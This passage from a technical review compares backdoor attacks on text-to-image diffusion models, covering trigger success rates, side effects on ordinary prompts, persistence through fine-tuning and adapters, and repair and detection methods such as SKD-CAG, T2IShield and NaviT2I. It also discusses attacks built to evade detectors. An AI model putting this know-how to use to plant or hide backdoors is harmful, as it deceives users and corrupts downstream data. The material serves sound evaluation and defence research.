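Lin and colleagues are better placed to compare the attacks, because BackdoorDM is mainly meant to test other people's methods. They used five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn dogs into cats, and tested them on captions from MS-COCO instead of a single short template. To measure whether the rest of the picture still matched the prompt, they had GPT-4o list the other things the prompt asked for, such as a beach or a young man, and check what share of them appeared.

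| Attack | Success, ViT classifier | Success, GPT-4o | Other content kept | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 4.8 minutes |
| Textual Inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 39 minutes |
| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 44 minutes |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17 seconds |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 3.8 hours |

No attack did well on both measures. The two that produced a cat most reliably lost most of the scene around it, and the two that kept most of the scene often failed to produce the cat. Rickrolling lost the scene because the version tested replaces the user's whole prompt. Textual Inversion's loss of the scene agrees with the user study by Ruiz and colleagues, in which participants strongly preferred DreamBooth for following the rest of a prompt.

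A success rate on its own therefore favours attacks that discard the scene. If a prompt asks for a dog on a beach beside a young man, a picture that contains only a cat counts as a complete success. The CLIP score between a triggered image and the full target description gives a different ranking, with EvilEdit highest at 26.7 and Textual Inversion lowest at 19.8.

The ViT classifier probably adds to this bias, because it gives one label to the whole picture. On Lin and colleagues' ordinary prompts for a dog, it found one in only 49% to 54% of images. Low rates are therefore normal for busy scenes even without a trigger, which makes EvilEdit's 37.1% look less poor. This would also explain why the two judges' scores differ most for EvilEdit, which keeps the most of the scene, and least for Rickrolling, which leaves little except the cat.

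GPT-4o found a cat in 61.1% of EvilEdit's triggered images, compared with 100% in the original paper and 2.2% in Li and colleagues' test of the same two animals. DreamBooth showed the reverse pattern, with a success rate of 97.2% in Li and colleagues' test and 51.3% in the benchmark. Rickrolling was the most consistent of the older attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with success rates between 87% and 98% in tests by Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues.

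BadT2I is the closest we have to a direct comparison between an original result and a repeat. Zhai and colleagues reported that 65.8% of dogs became cats when the trigger was present, while the benchmark found 40.3% with GPT-4o as the judge. Both tests used 500 training pairs, but the judge, the test prompts and the version of Stable Diffusion may all have contributed to the difference.

Replacing an object is also BadT2I's hardest task. In the same benchmark, its corner patch appeared in 99.6% of triggered images and its black-and-white style in 91.3%. BadT2I kept about 90% of the other content in both cases. Lin and colleagues suggest that these targets are easier because they don't conflict with the prompt, since a picture can show a dog and be black and white. Nearly all the comparisons in which BadT2I loses to newer attacks use object replacement, so they make it look weaker than it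 is for other purposes.

The benchmark's main weakness is that its object test uses only one pair of concepts. DreamBooth beat EvilEdit by 95 percentage points when Li and colleagues turned dogs into cats, but by only 33 when they turned cars into cows, so the order of the five attacks could change with a different pair.

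## What happens to images from ordinary prompts

Most prompts given to a backdoored model don't contain the trigger, so a user's experience of the model depends mainly on how the backdoor affects other prompts. It can lower the quality of all the model's images or change how the model interprets certain words, usually ones close to the trigger. Users can also get the target by accident if the trigger is a common phrase, although the backdoor is then working as intended. Researchers have often measured the general loss of quality, less often the changes to particular words, and hardly ever accidental activation.

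### Seven everyday objects

Huang and colleagues ran the clearest test of how backdoored models draw ordinary objects. For each personalisation method, they used ten models, one for each pairing of a trigger ("[V] car" or "[V] fridge") with one of five target objects. They asked each model for "a photo of" a car, a fridge and the four targets other than its own, then used CLIP to classify 100 images per object and model.

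They also calculated FID for each object, using the clean model's images as the reference. The clean model's own FID compares two sets of its images generated from different starting noise, so it shows how much the score varies by chance. The figures for the two attacks are averages over the backdoored models.

| Object | Recognised, clean model | Recognised, Textual Inversion | Recognised, DreamBooth | FID, clean model | FID, Textual Inversion | FID, DreamBooth |
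|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 82.3 |
| Bowl | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 77.2 |
| Can | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 16.2 | 16.8 | 79.7 |
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 66.5 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 74.8 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 85.0 |
| Fridge | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 95.0 |

The Textual Inversion models did as well as the clean one, and a further test with 17 objects gave the same result. This is expected because a prompt without the new dictionary entry passes through an unchanged model. The small differences, such as the better score for fridges, must be due to chance.

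The DreamBooth models produced a recognisable object in only about a quarter of images. The worst one, with the trigger "[V] fridge" and a dog as the target, drew the other six objects recognisably in 0% to 5% of images and had a perfect attack success rate. But a model that drew a dog for every prompt would get the same scores, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the trigger had any effect. Huang and colleagues don't report what the unrecognised images showed.

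The damage extended beyond the word in the trigger, but it was worse for that word. When the prompt was for a fridge, fewer than 1% of images from the models with the trigger "[V] fridge" showed one, compared with 12% from those with "[V] car". When the prompt was for a car, about a tenth of images from the "[V] car" models showed one, compared with a third from the others.

In the same study's count, the model with the trigger "[V] car" and a dog as the target drew a recognisable car in only 15% of images. Yet the sample pictures for a DreamBooth backdoor with this trigger and target show normal cars, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack left the model's concept of "car" unchanged. Several other claims about spillover also rest on a few sample pictures, so they could be wrong in the same way.

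### Was DreamBooth's safeguard on?

Huang and colleagues don't mention using the prior-preservation loss, DreamBooth's usual protection against this kind of damage. They used the default settings of Hugging Face's public training script, which leave this loss off, so they probably trained without it.

With the safeguard on, training would also have included images of ordinary cars paired with the prompt "a car", which should directly protect the word "car". The safeguard might also protect other objects somewhat by limiting how far the denoiser's weights move, but no published study appears to have repeated the seven-object test with it on.

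A DreamBooth backdoor can apparently be less destructive than this. Wang and colleagues ran the attack with their own trigger and target and tested it on 10,000 MS-COCO captions. The CLIP score fell from 26.33 to 25.75 and FID rose from 16.16 to 21.06. The images clearly got worse, but a model that could no longer generate most everyday objects would probably have scored much worse.

The test prompts may explain part of the difference. DreamBooth training captions usually begin with "a photo of", as did every prompt in the seven-object test. The models may have learned to associate that opening with the target. This would affect MS-COCO captions less because they are worded more freely.

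### Small changes in large averages

Wang and colleagues used the same captions to measure the effect of EvilEdit and three older attacks. The first three columns of figures in the table are their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column gives the FIDs that Guo and colleagues measured for the same attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Model | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID, version 1.5 | FID, version 2.1 |
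|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.33 | 0 | 16.16 | 19.47 |
| EvilEdit | 26.31 | 0.16 | 16.29 | 45.48 |
| Rickrolling | 26.14 | 0.20 | 17.11 | 30.11 |
| BadT2I | 26.30 | 0.22 | 16.52 | 46.52 |
| Personalisation (DreamBooth) | 25.75 | 0.51 | 21.06 | 41.15 |

EvilEdit raised FID by less than 1% in the first test, but FID more than doubled in the second. Using the common word "cat" as EvilEdit's trigger in the second test could explain some of the extra damage, but the older attacks also did far worse in that test. BadT2I had the highest FID, although its inventors found scores within half a point of the clean model's. Something about the test or the base model therefore probably raised all the scores. When Lyu and colleagues re-ran the attacks on version 1.5, they got FIDs of 16.31 for EvilEdit and 16.56 for BadT2I, close to those in the first test.

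Guo and colleagues also report an LPIPS of 0.40 for EvilEdit and treat lower values as better. They calculated it from prompts that contained the trigger, so it doesn't measure how much the backdoor changes images from ordinary prompts. A working backdoor is supposed to change the picture when the trigger is present, and an attack that did nothing would score zero.

Wang and colleagues' LPIPS figures measure how much a backdoor changes individual pictures, because they come from ordinary prompts and matched starting noise. Without the matching, the figures would also include chance differences between pictures. EvilEdit's score of 0.16 therefore shows that it altered individual pictures, even though FID and the CLIP score hardly changed.

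A picture can change without getting worse. BadT2I's LPIPS was 0.22, but its CLIP score was almost the same as the clean model's, which suggests that its pictures still matched the captions about as well. LPIPS rises if a cat faces left instead of right, even though the user still gets a cat. To find out whether a word has lost its meaning, researchers also need to check what the pictures show.

### How an average hides a damaged word

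Suppose a test has 500 prompts, and only one of them names a concept that the backdoor has damaged. If the CLIP score for that prompt falls by 10 points and the other 499 stay the same, the mean falls by

$$\frac{10}{500} = 0.02$$

Wang and colleagues measured this same fall of 0.02 for EvilEdit, from 26.33 to 26.31. A fall of this size could come from a tiny change in every picture or from the near-total loss of one concept. Using more captions wouldn't distinguish the two. If one caption in 500 still names the damaged concept, a test with 10,000 captions has 20 such captions, and the mean again falls by 0.02.

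An average LPIPS has the same weakness. If the score for one pair of images in 500 rises by 0.5, the mean rises by only 0.001. FID can even improve while images of a particular concept get worse. This happened when Orgad and colleagues tested benign edits that spoiled about a fifth of the images of closely related things.

These measures can show that an attack hasn't ruined the model as a whole. Showing that ordinary images are unaffected also requires testing prompts with the words whose images are most likely to change.

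### The penalty and the number of backdoors

EvilEdit's penalty, $\lambda$, limits how far the edit changes each matrix. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1,000, with 1 as the default. LPIPS rose as the penalty shrank, and at 0.001 the model was useless for ordinary prompts. The attack success rate changed much less, so a high success rate doesn't show that the model still works for ordinary prompts.

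The rank-one formula for the plain edit doesn't predict such a collapse, because it gives almost the same result for any very small $\lambda$. The list of protected words may be the cause. With almost no penalty, the edit has to redirect "beautiful cat" completely and keep "cat" exactly where it was. Since the two embeddings are close together, this takes a large change to the matrix, which also moves other words. In the earlier two-dimensional example, reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to almost 0 would protect the neighbour perfectly but move the unrelated word nearly three times as far.

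Adding more backdoors also increases the damage. When Wang and colleagues planted up to five in one model, LPIPS rose as they added more, although the backdoors kept working. They warn that the altered model would eventually differ too much from the clean one to be usable, but they didn't test enough backdoors to find that point.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar decline when they loaded several MasqLoRA adapters together. These are the CLIP scores for ordinary prompts:

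| Adapters loaded | Object adapters | Style adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.22 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 31.1 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 23.4 |

The backdoors may not have caused this decline. Harmless adapters also interfere with each other, especially when each applies its own style to the whole image, and the test had no comparison group of four clean adapters.

### Words close to the trigger

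Images for the individual words in a trigger phrase are the most likely to change, so EvilEdit protects those words. When Huang and colleagues used DreamBooth to plant a backdoor with the trigger "beautiful car", their sample images for "beautiful" and for "car" both changed.

With MasqLoRA, "car" itself began to produce cats when Lyu and colleagues gave the contrastive loss too much weight. The extra weight barely improved the attack's success rate, which had already levelled off at a weight of about 1, the setting they chose. They don't report how often "car" produced a cat at any setting, so it could still happen occasionally at the chosen one.

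The backdoor can also damage images from prompts that don't contain the trigger, since Liu and Zhang found that most of the trigger's close neighbours activate the backdoor too. These neighbours often resemble the trigger in meaning or spelling, as "fashionable" resembles "fashion". Their scanner measures how strongly an adapter responds to each token in the dictionary, and the neighbours rank near the top.

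The affected region can be large. For one secret code, tested on newer image models, more than 900 neighbouring tokens had raised responses. But a raised response doesn't mean that a token produces the target, and Liu and Zhang don't report how many of the 900 did, or an activation rate for neighbours in general. Their finding that most neighbours activate the backdoor seems to concern the tokens that their scanner ranked highest, which were the most likely to do so.

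The most detailed counts of false triggers are for SemBD and AttnBackdoor. An average over MS-COCO captions would not show either attack's false triggers, because most of those captions have nothing to do with the trigger.

### What benign edits do to neighbouring concepts

Researchers who remove unwanted concepts from image models have studied local damage more closely. Their results are most relevant to EvilEdit because one of the methods they test, UCE, uses nearly the same formula. The comparison isn't exact, since removing a whole concept such as "cat" may cause more damage than redirecting a phrase.

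Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE from 79 everyday objects. They combined each object with three sizes, three colours and three materials, in prompts such as "a small red wooden car". This gave 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in total. They generated four images for each prompt with the clean and the edited model, using the same random seeds, and checked whether each image contained the requested thing.

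For concepts that the edit was supposed to preserve, the clean model succeeded in 92% of images, UCE in 67%, and the other five methods in 53% to 58%. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the removed one, whether Saha and colleagues measured closeness by CLIP embeddings or by the number of attributes that differed. After they removed "blue couch", for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

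They also found that a removed object's attributes can move to something else in the picture. When they removed "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the bird came out wooden. In prompts of this kind, the second object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of the clean model's images and 52% of the UCE-edited model's. A test that only checks whether the picture contains a bird would miss this.

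Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found milder damage from UCE with a benchmark called EraseBench. They removed a concept such as "cat" and tested visually similar ones, such as "tiger", with at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. The size of the effect depended on how they measured it:

| Measure | Clean model | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
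| CLIP recognises the similar object | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| An AI model confirms that the requested object is there | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| Freedom from visible flaws, concepts similar to "cat" | 87.7 | 72.4 |

The first difference is within the margin of error. The last is large, which suggests the edited model still drew recognisable animals but drew them badly, for instance with misplaced body parts. In a small study, 11 people compared 50 pairs of images and mostly preferred those from the clean model for overall quality and lack of distortion.

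The two benchmarks give different results for how much UCE harms other concepts, and their prompts may explain part of the difference. Many prompts in SEE share a word for colour, size or material with the removed concept, which brings them closer to it. A backdoor with a trigger like "beautiful cat" could affect other prompts that contain "beautiful" in the same way.

Amara and colleagues also tested whether a list of protected concepts prevents the damage. When they removed "cat", protecting unrelated things such as a house or a boat didn't help. Protecting similar animals, including tigers and panthers, improved images of those animals but didn't fully restore their quality. Cats also reappeared more often as more similar animals were added to the list. This suggests that a backdoor's trigger would become less reliable as the edit protected more concepts similar to it. EvilEdit's list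 contains only the trigger's own words, so it mostly avoids this problem but leaves similar concepts unprotected.

### When a user types the trigger by chance

Even a backdoor with no spillover can affect people who don't know about it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that draws a speed limit sign whenever a prompt says "stop sign". If someone used the model's pictures, without checking them, to train software that recognises traffic signs, every request for a stop sign would add a wrong example to the training data.

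How often ordinary prompts activate a backdoor depends on the trigger phrase and the number of users, and none of the attack studies measures how often people type the triggers. Lyu and colleagues note that a popular adapter can reach hundreds of thousands of downloads. If 200,000 people each wrote 50 prompts with such an adapter and one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the backdoor would activate about 1,000 times, but more than 99% of the users would never see it.

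Backdoors triggered by common phrases affect more users than those triggered by secret codes or rare characters, but they are also more likely to be discovered, because some affected users might compare their images.

Accidental activation can also distort measurements of images from ordinary prompts. Many MS-COCO captions contain the word "cat", for example. If that word is the trigger, including those captions makes the backdoor look like general damage, but excluding them hides what a typical user would see. A study could avoid both problems by reporting results separately for captions with and without the trigger and stating how many are in each group.

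### Testing concept by concept

No published study appears to have run SEE or EraseBench on a backdoored model, but their methods would suit one. An evaluation would first test the words inside the trigger, then their close neighbours in the embedding space and phrases that share an adjective with the trigger. It should also test the target, since Chen and Zhu's black-and-white backdoor interfered with ordinary requests for black-and-white photos. Testing unrelated concepts would show how much of the damage is general.

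Each prompt should go to the clean and the altered model with the same starting noise. The judge would then check every picture for both the requested thing and the target, because the backdoor may add a zebra to a picture of a cat without removing the cat. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) uses a similar check for removed concepts. A model that had supposedly lost Van Gogh's style still painted in it when the prompt asked for "a painting of starry night" without naming him.

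The test would also need a control, because harmless training changes a model too. For an adapter, the right control is a clean adapter with the same advertised purpose, preferably several, to show how much clean adapters vary. For an attack that trains the denoiser or the text encoder, the right control is a model given the same amount of training without the backdoor, as in the Rickrolling study.

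An evaluation should report results for each concept separately, including the worst ones, and use enough images to detect rare failures. If a neighbouring word produces the target 1% of the time, a test with 100 images has a 37% chance of never showing it, and a test with 300 has a 5% chance.

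## Whether the backdoor survives later changes to the model

Most of the results so far are for models as the attacker released them, but many people first fine-tune a downloaded model on a small collection of their own pictures. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically fine-tune, merge or adapt a downloaded checkpoint before redeploying it. Others load adapters without changing the weights. None of these users is trying to remove a backdoor, and most don't suspect there is one.

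### Why unrelated training can leave a backdoor alone

Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the new pictures. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be a loss that is low while the trigger reliably produces the target, $G_{\text{bd}}$ its gradient, and $g$ the gradient of the user's own training loss. After one small training step of size $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta g) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g\cdot G_{\text{bd}}$$

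*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses this approximation to examine why some backdoors outlast harmless training. Harmless training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles, and strengthens it if they point in roughly the same direction.

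The same reasoning applies to the key and value matrices of an image model. If a caption contains a token with embedding $c$, and $e$ is the error signal at the layer's output, one training step moves the output for the trigger by

$$-\eta\,(c\cdot c_{tr})\,e$$

When a user fine-tunes the model, captions with words close to the trigger in embedding space therefore disturb the attacker's edit most. EvilEdit's spillover depends on the same closeness but runs in the other direction, with the attacker's edit affecting nearby words.

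Training on captions that don't contain the trigger also doesn't specifically push the trigger back towards its original meaning, although its output may drift. But both formulas cover only a single training step, and small changes can add up over thousands of steps.

Training a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so the attacker's edit stays in the model unchanged. The adapter can mask the backdoor, but the backdoor returns when the user unloads the adapter.

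### Fine-tuning on pictures

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted with BadT2I survives further fine-tuning. They planted the corner patch in 4,000 training steps, then fine-tuned the model on captioned images from LAION-Aesthetics, a public collection. They measured the mean squared difference between the corner of each triggered picture and the intended patch. After 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was still only 0.068.

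Their standard trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character that ordinary captions rarely contain, so the result fits the explanation above. The test was also mild. The backdoor training had used the same collection, so the model already fitted such pictures and the later training had little to correct.

The backdoor was much less durable when the fine-tuning captions contained the trigger. Zhai and colleagues put the trigger at the start of some captions, where it had been during the attack, and paired those captions with normal pictures. The patch vanished soon after fine-tuning began. When they inserted the trigger at random positions instead, the backdoor weakened only gradually.

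Wang and colleagues tested EvilEdit's backdoor by fine-tuning the model on captioned Pokémon pictures, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA with the default settings of a public training script. They conclude that the backdoor is robust, but their paper reports inconsistent results. The introduction gives a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps of full fine-tuning, while the experiment section gives up to 80% after the same number of steps. Both figures describe the best result rather than a typical one. The plotted results run to 15,000 steps, so at least one of the step counts may be a mistake. The plot's success-rate scale starts at 70%, which suggests that the backdoor still worked in most images at the end.

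Fine-tuning on pictures of cartoon creatures is an easy test for a backdoor that turns a "beautiful cat" into a zebra to survive. Fine-tuning on captioned photographs of cats should disturb the trigger more, because the embeddings are closer to the trigger's, but neither study trained on the trigger's subject.

### Adapters about the trigger's subject

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who combined an encoder altered by TWIST with ten adapters from Civitai. Five were unrelated to the backdoor, such as one for gym storerooms, and five were about dogs, the trigger's subject. They repeated the test with Rickrolling.

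| Adapter loaded | Success, TWIST | Success, Rickrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated adapters, average | 88% | 81% |
| Five dog adapters, average | 64% | 50% |
| – "NovaDog" | 97.4% | 81.0% |
| – "cute-dog" | 93.2% | 79.4% |
| – "Dog Side Eye" | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| – "Dog-Bichon-Maltes" | 41.0% | 4.2% |
| – "dogshake" | 0% | 0% |

Unrelated adapters weakened the backdoor only moderately. Li and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% for TWIST's dog-to-cat edit without an adapter, so the five adapters lowered the rate by at most 12 points on average. The lowest rate with any of them was 77.6%.

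The 64% average for the dog adapters is misleading, because no single adapter gave a result near it. Three left the backdoor almost intact, one cut its success rate by more than half and one disabled it. Li and colleagues describe such failures as rare and suspect that the edit and the adapter conflict. But in their small sample, two of the five adapters on the trigger's subject caused such a failure.

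Both attacks did worst with the same two adapters, even though the attacks alter the encoder in quite different ways, so the cause is probably in the adapters. "dogshake" may push the denoiser so strongly towards its own subject that the encoder's description of a cat has no effect, or it may also change the text encoder and give "dog" a new embedding. Either way, a user can disable a backdoor by accident and would have no way of noticing.

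### Several adapters at once

A backdoor in an adapter also has to work when other adapters are loaded. Lyu and colleagues loaded up to four MasqLoRA adapters together, each with its own backdoor, so the backdoors could interfere with one another. *LoRango* tested its matched pairs alongside up to four unrelated adapters. The table gives success rates by the number of adapters loaded in addition to the one or two that contain the backdoor.

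| Extra adapters | MasqLoRA, object | MasqLoRA, style | LoRango, subject | LoRango, style | LoRango, material | LoRango, layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 96.8% | 77.2% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 68.7% | 99% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.5% | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | 99% | 87% | 95% | 95% |

Style was the most fragile in both studies, probably because a style has to compete with the other adapters over the whole picture. Some of MasqLoRA's decline may also reflect worse pictures in general, since the CLIP scores for ordinary prompts also fell. Each LoRango rate comes from only 100 images, so drops of four points could be chance, though the drop from 98% to 87% for style is unlikely to be.

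The success rate also doesn't show how strong the effect is, and adding unrelated adapters can weaken or strengthen it. *LoRango* used CLIP to measure how far the pictures moved towards the target, compared with a clean pair of adapters. With four extra adapters, the movement towards the target style shrank to 69% of its original size. With one extra adapter, the change of layout grew to 135%.

Users also change settings such as resolution, guidance scale, adapter strength and the number of denoising steps. LoRango's success rate stayed between 81% and 99% across the settings tested and was lowest at 30 steps.

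### Other base models and other people's backdoors

People may also load an adapter onto a base model its maker never used. *LoRango* moved its adapters from SDXL to RealVisXL, a version of SDXL tuned for photorealistic pictures, without retraining them.

| Target | Success, SDXL | Success, RealVisXL | Movement towards target, SDXL | Movement towards target, RealVisXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 100% | 100% | 0.085 | 0.072 |
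| Style | 98% | 96% | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| Material | 99% | 98% | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| Layout | 99% | 95% | 0.025 | 0.014 |

The target appeared almost as often as before, but the changes of style and layout were only about half as strong. Harmless adapters transfer between related models in the same way, because the matrices have the same shapes and fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their earlier values. The result doesn't apply to models with a different design, because the adapter files wouldn't fit them.

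A model modified by several people can also collect backdoors from attackers who don't know about each other. *Awakening the Hydra* reports that these backdoors interfere, which makes the earlier ones less reliable and lowers image quality, probably because different attackers may tie the same word to incompatible images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a training method designed to limit this interference and kept the success rate at about 95% with eight attackers and 500 pairs of concepts.

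### Removing a backdoor on purpose

The simplest remedy is to replace the altered part. If the backdoor is in a text encoder, installing the official encoder removes it completely, and if it is in an adapter, the user can unload the file. Replacing a denoiser has a bigger drawback, because the user loses any improvements the downloaded version had over the original.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair a model without a clean copy. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, use the fact that a backdoored model still responds correctly when the trigger is absent. In their method, SKD-CAG, the model acts as its own teacher. The teacher receives a prompt without the trigger, the student receives the same prompt with it, and training makes the student's noise prediction match the teacher's:

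$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{student}}(y\oplus\text{trigger}) - \epsilon_{\text{teacher}}(y)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

The second term compares the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. The trigger has no map in the teacher's prompt, so the method needs a substitute. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried random noise, which scatters the trigger's influence over the picture; a black image, which suppresses that influence; and the map of a random word.

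The repair method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two BadT2I backdoors, a corner patch and a black-and-white style. The table shows how many images from 100 triggered prompts people judged clean after the repair.

| Repair method | Patch removed | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on original images with triggered captions | 97% | 81% |
| Self-teaching without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
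| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 85% |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 93% |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 76% |

The headline removal rates, 100% for the patch and 93% for the style, come from two different versions of the method. Someone who didn't know the type of backdoor would have to choose one, and the black-image version looks like the better choice. Adding the attention maps raises the removal rate by only three points over plain self-teaching for each backdoor, which could be chance with 100 images. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues trained on the maps alone, the backdoor remained in every image. They report that the maps help mainly by keeping the repaired pictures closer to the originals.

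Fine-tuning on the original images worked nearly as well against the patch, which is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' earlier test, but a victim seldom has those images. Concept erasure, which treats the trigger as an unwanted concept, removed few of the patches and blurred the pictures. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that planted associations can survive some concept-erasure techniques.

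SKD-CAG requires the defender to know the trigger, though part of it can be enough. The patch's trigger was the phrase "New Trigger". Training with only "New" removed 99% of the patches, and training with only "Trigger" removed 95%. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) proposes a related repair for the same two kinds of backdoor and also assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

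Backdoors are easier to remove when their triggers add no meaning to the prompt. If the trigger is the plain word "dog", as in TWIST's tests, deleting it from "a photo of a dog" leaves the teacher model with no subject to draw. *Backdoor Sentinel* points out that blindly unlearning a backdoor that replaces one concept with another can also erase the original concept. A model that drew zebras for "dog" might stop doing so but be unable to draw dogs either.

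SKD-CAG also retrains only the denoiser, so it is poorly suited to removing a backdoor in the text encoder. If the encoder turns the trigger into the same vectors as "a white teapot", the denoiser receives the same input for a triggered prompt as for an ordinary teapot request. Training it to ignore those vectors would also degrade the images it produces for ordinary teapot requests.

*Backdoor Sentinel* describes a repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger. A detector first flags a suspicious prompt and the denoising steps at which the model behaved abnormally. The repair method then generates variations of the prompt that keep its content, and therefore the trigger. It uses a reference model to build training examples from these variations, and fine-tunes the suspect model only at the flagged steps. Across five kinds of attack, including EvilEdit and the personalisation attack, the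 repair neutralised an average of 98.5% of triggered samples, with a mild loss of image quality. It can begin only after someone has triggered the backdoor and the detector has flagged the prompt.

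## How backdoors are detected

Most published detectors, like the one in *Backdoor Sentinel*, check each prompt as the model runs it, so they can't detect a backdoor until a prompt contains its trigger. A smaller group checks a model or adapter file before anyone uses it, and these detectors have to work without knowing the trigger.

A detector's detection rate is the share of triggered prompts or backdoored files that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary prompts or files that it flags. Some papers instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

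### Detectors that expect the trigger to take over the picture

In an ordinary picture of a cat on a bench, the cross-attention map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "bench" covers the bench. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that when a prompt contains a trigger planted by Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, the other words' maps become similar to the trigger's map. This happens because the trigger has to suppress the rest of the prompt to produce its target.

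T2IShield averages each token's map over the 50 denoising steps. It then measures how far the maps $M^{(i)}$ of the $L$ tokens lie from their mean $\bar M$:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

A low value means the maps are too alike, and the method flags the prompt. This simple version caught 97.8% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts and 95.8% of VillanDiffusion's, but about a third of the prompts it flagged in the VillanDiffusion test were ordinary. A second version, which compares the maps' covariance, reduced that share to a fifth. But it needs a classifier trained on thousands of triggered prompts, so the defender must already have examples of backdoors.

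*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoors using only the finished images, so people who access a model through a website can also use it. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates an image from each version and measures how similar the images are. The images should vary if the prompt is ordinary, but keep showing the backdoor's target if it contains the trigger.

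Both methods assume that the trigger controls the whole picture. This holds when a backdoor replaces the entire prompt, but most of the light methods change only one object. With EvilEdit, a "beautiful cat" walking among people becomes a zebra, still walking among people. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* that the attention maps for such a prompt look much like those for an ordinary one. UFID's random phrases also still change the rest of the scene. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does less well when the target images are varied, and its lowest AUC, 81% to 82%, was against personalisation attacks.

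Researchers have also designed attacks to be harder to detect, including *Trigger without Trace* (2025) and SemBD. Chen, Jiang and colleagues built SemBD to weaken this signal by spreading out the attention pattern.

### Detectors that look for a smaller change

Xu and colleagues' method, GrainPS, checks whether one word changes the meaning of another too much. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers, but EvilEdit gives "beautiful cat" the keys and values of "zebra".

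GrainPS pairs every word in the prompt with every word that names an object. For each pair, it compares the keys and values of the combination with those of the object word alone. Some harmless combinations also differ a lot, such as "motorcycle store" and "store", so GrainPS adjusts the score using BERT, a separate language model that independently estimates how much the meaning should change. Mismatches between neighbouring words count double, and GrainPS flags a word that causes enough mismatches as the suspected trigger.

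NaviT2I measures the effect of each word on the denoiser's internal activations. Some of the researchers behind BadT2I developed it (Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*). The method replaces one meaningful word at a time with a blank token. If $c$ is the original prompt and $c_k$ the prompt without word $k$, the word's score is

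$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert \mathcal{T}(c)-\mathcal{T}(c_k)\rVert_2}$$

where $\delta$ adds up the average changes in activation across the layers. Dividing by the change in the text embedding keeps a word from looking suspicious just because it carries a lot of meaning. The prompt's overall score is its highest $V_k$ divided by the mean of the other words' scores, after leaving out the top quarter.

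NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step, where the prompt has the most influence. A typical caption has about six meaningful words, so the check runs this step seven times, whereas generating a full picture takes 50 steps. In Zhai and colleagues' test, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, while T2IShield took 7.4 and UFID took 33. Most of T2IShield's time is spent generating the picture, which the user wants anyway, but this means it can give a warning only at the end.

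NaviT2I sets its detection threshold using only ordinary prompts, at 1.2 standard deviations above their mean score. If those scores are normally distributed, this threshold will flag about 11.5% of ordinary prompts.

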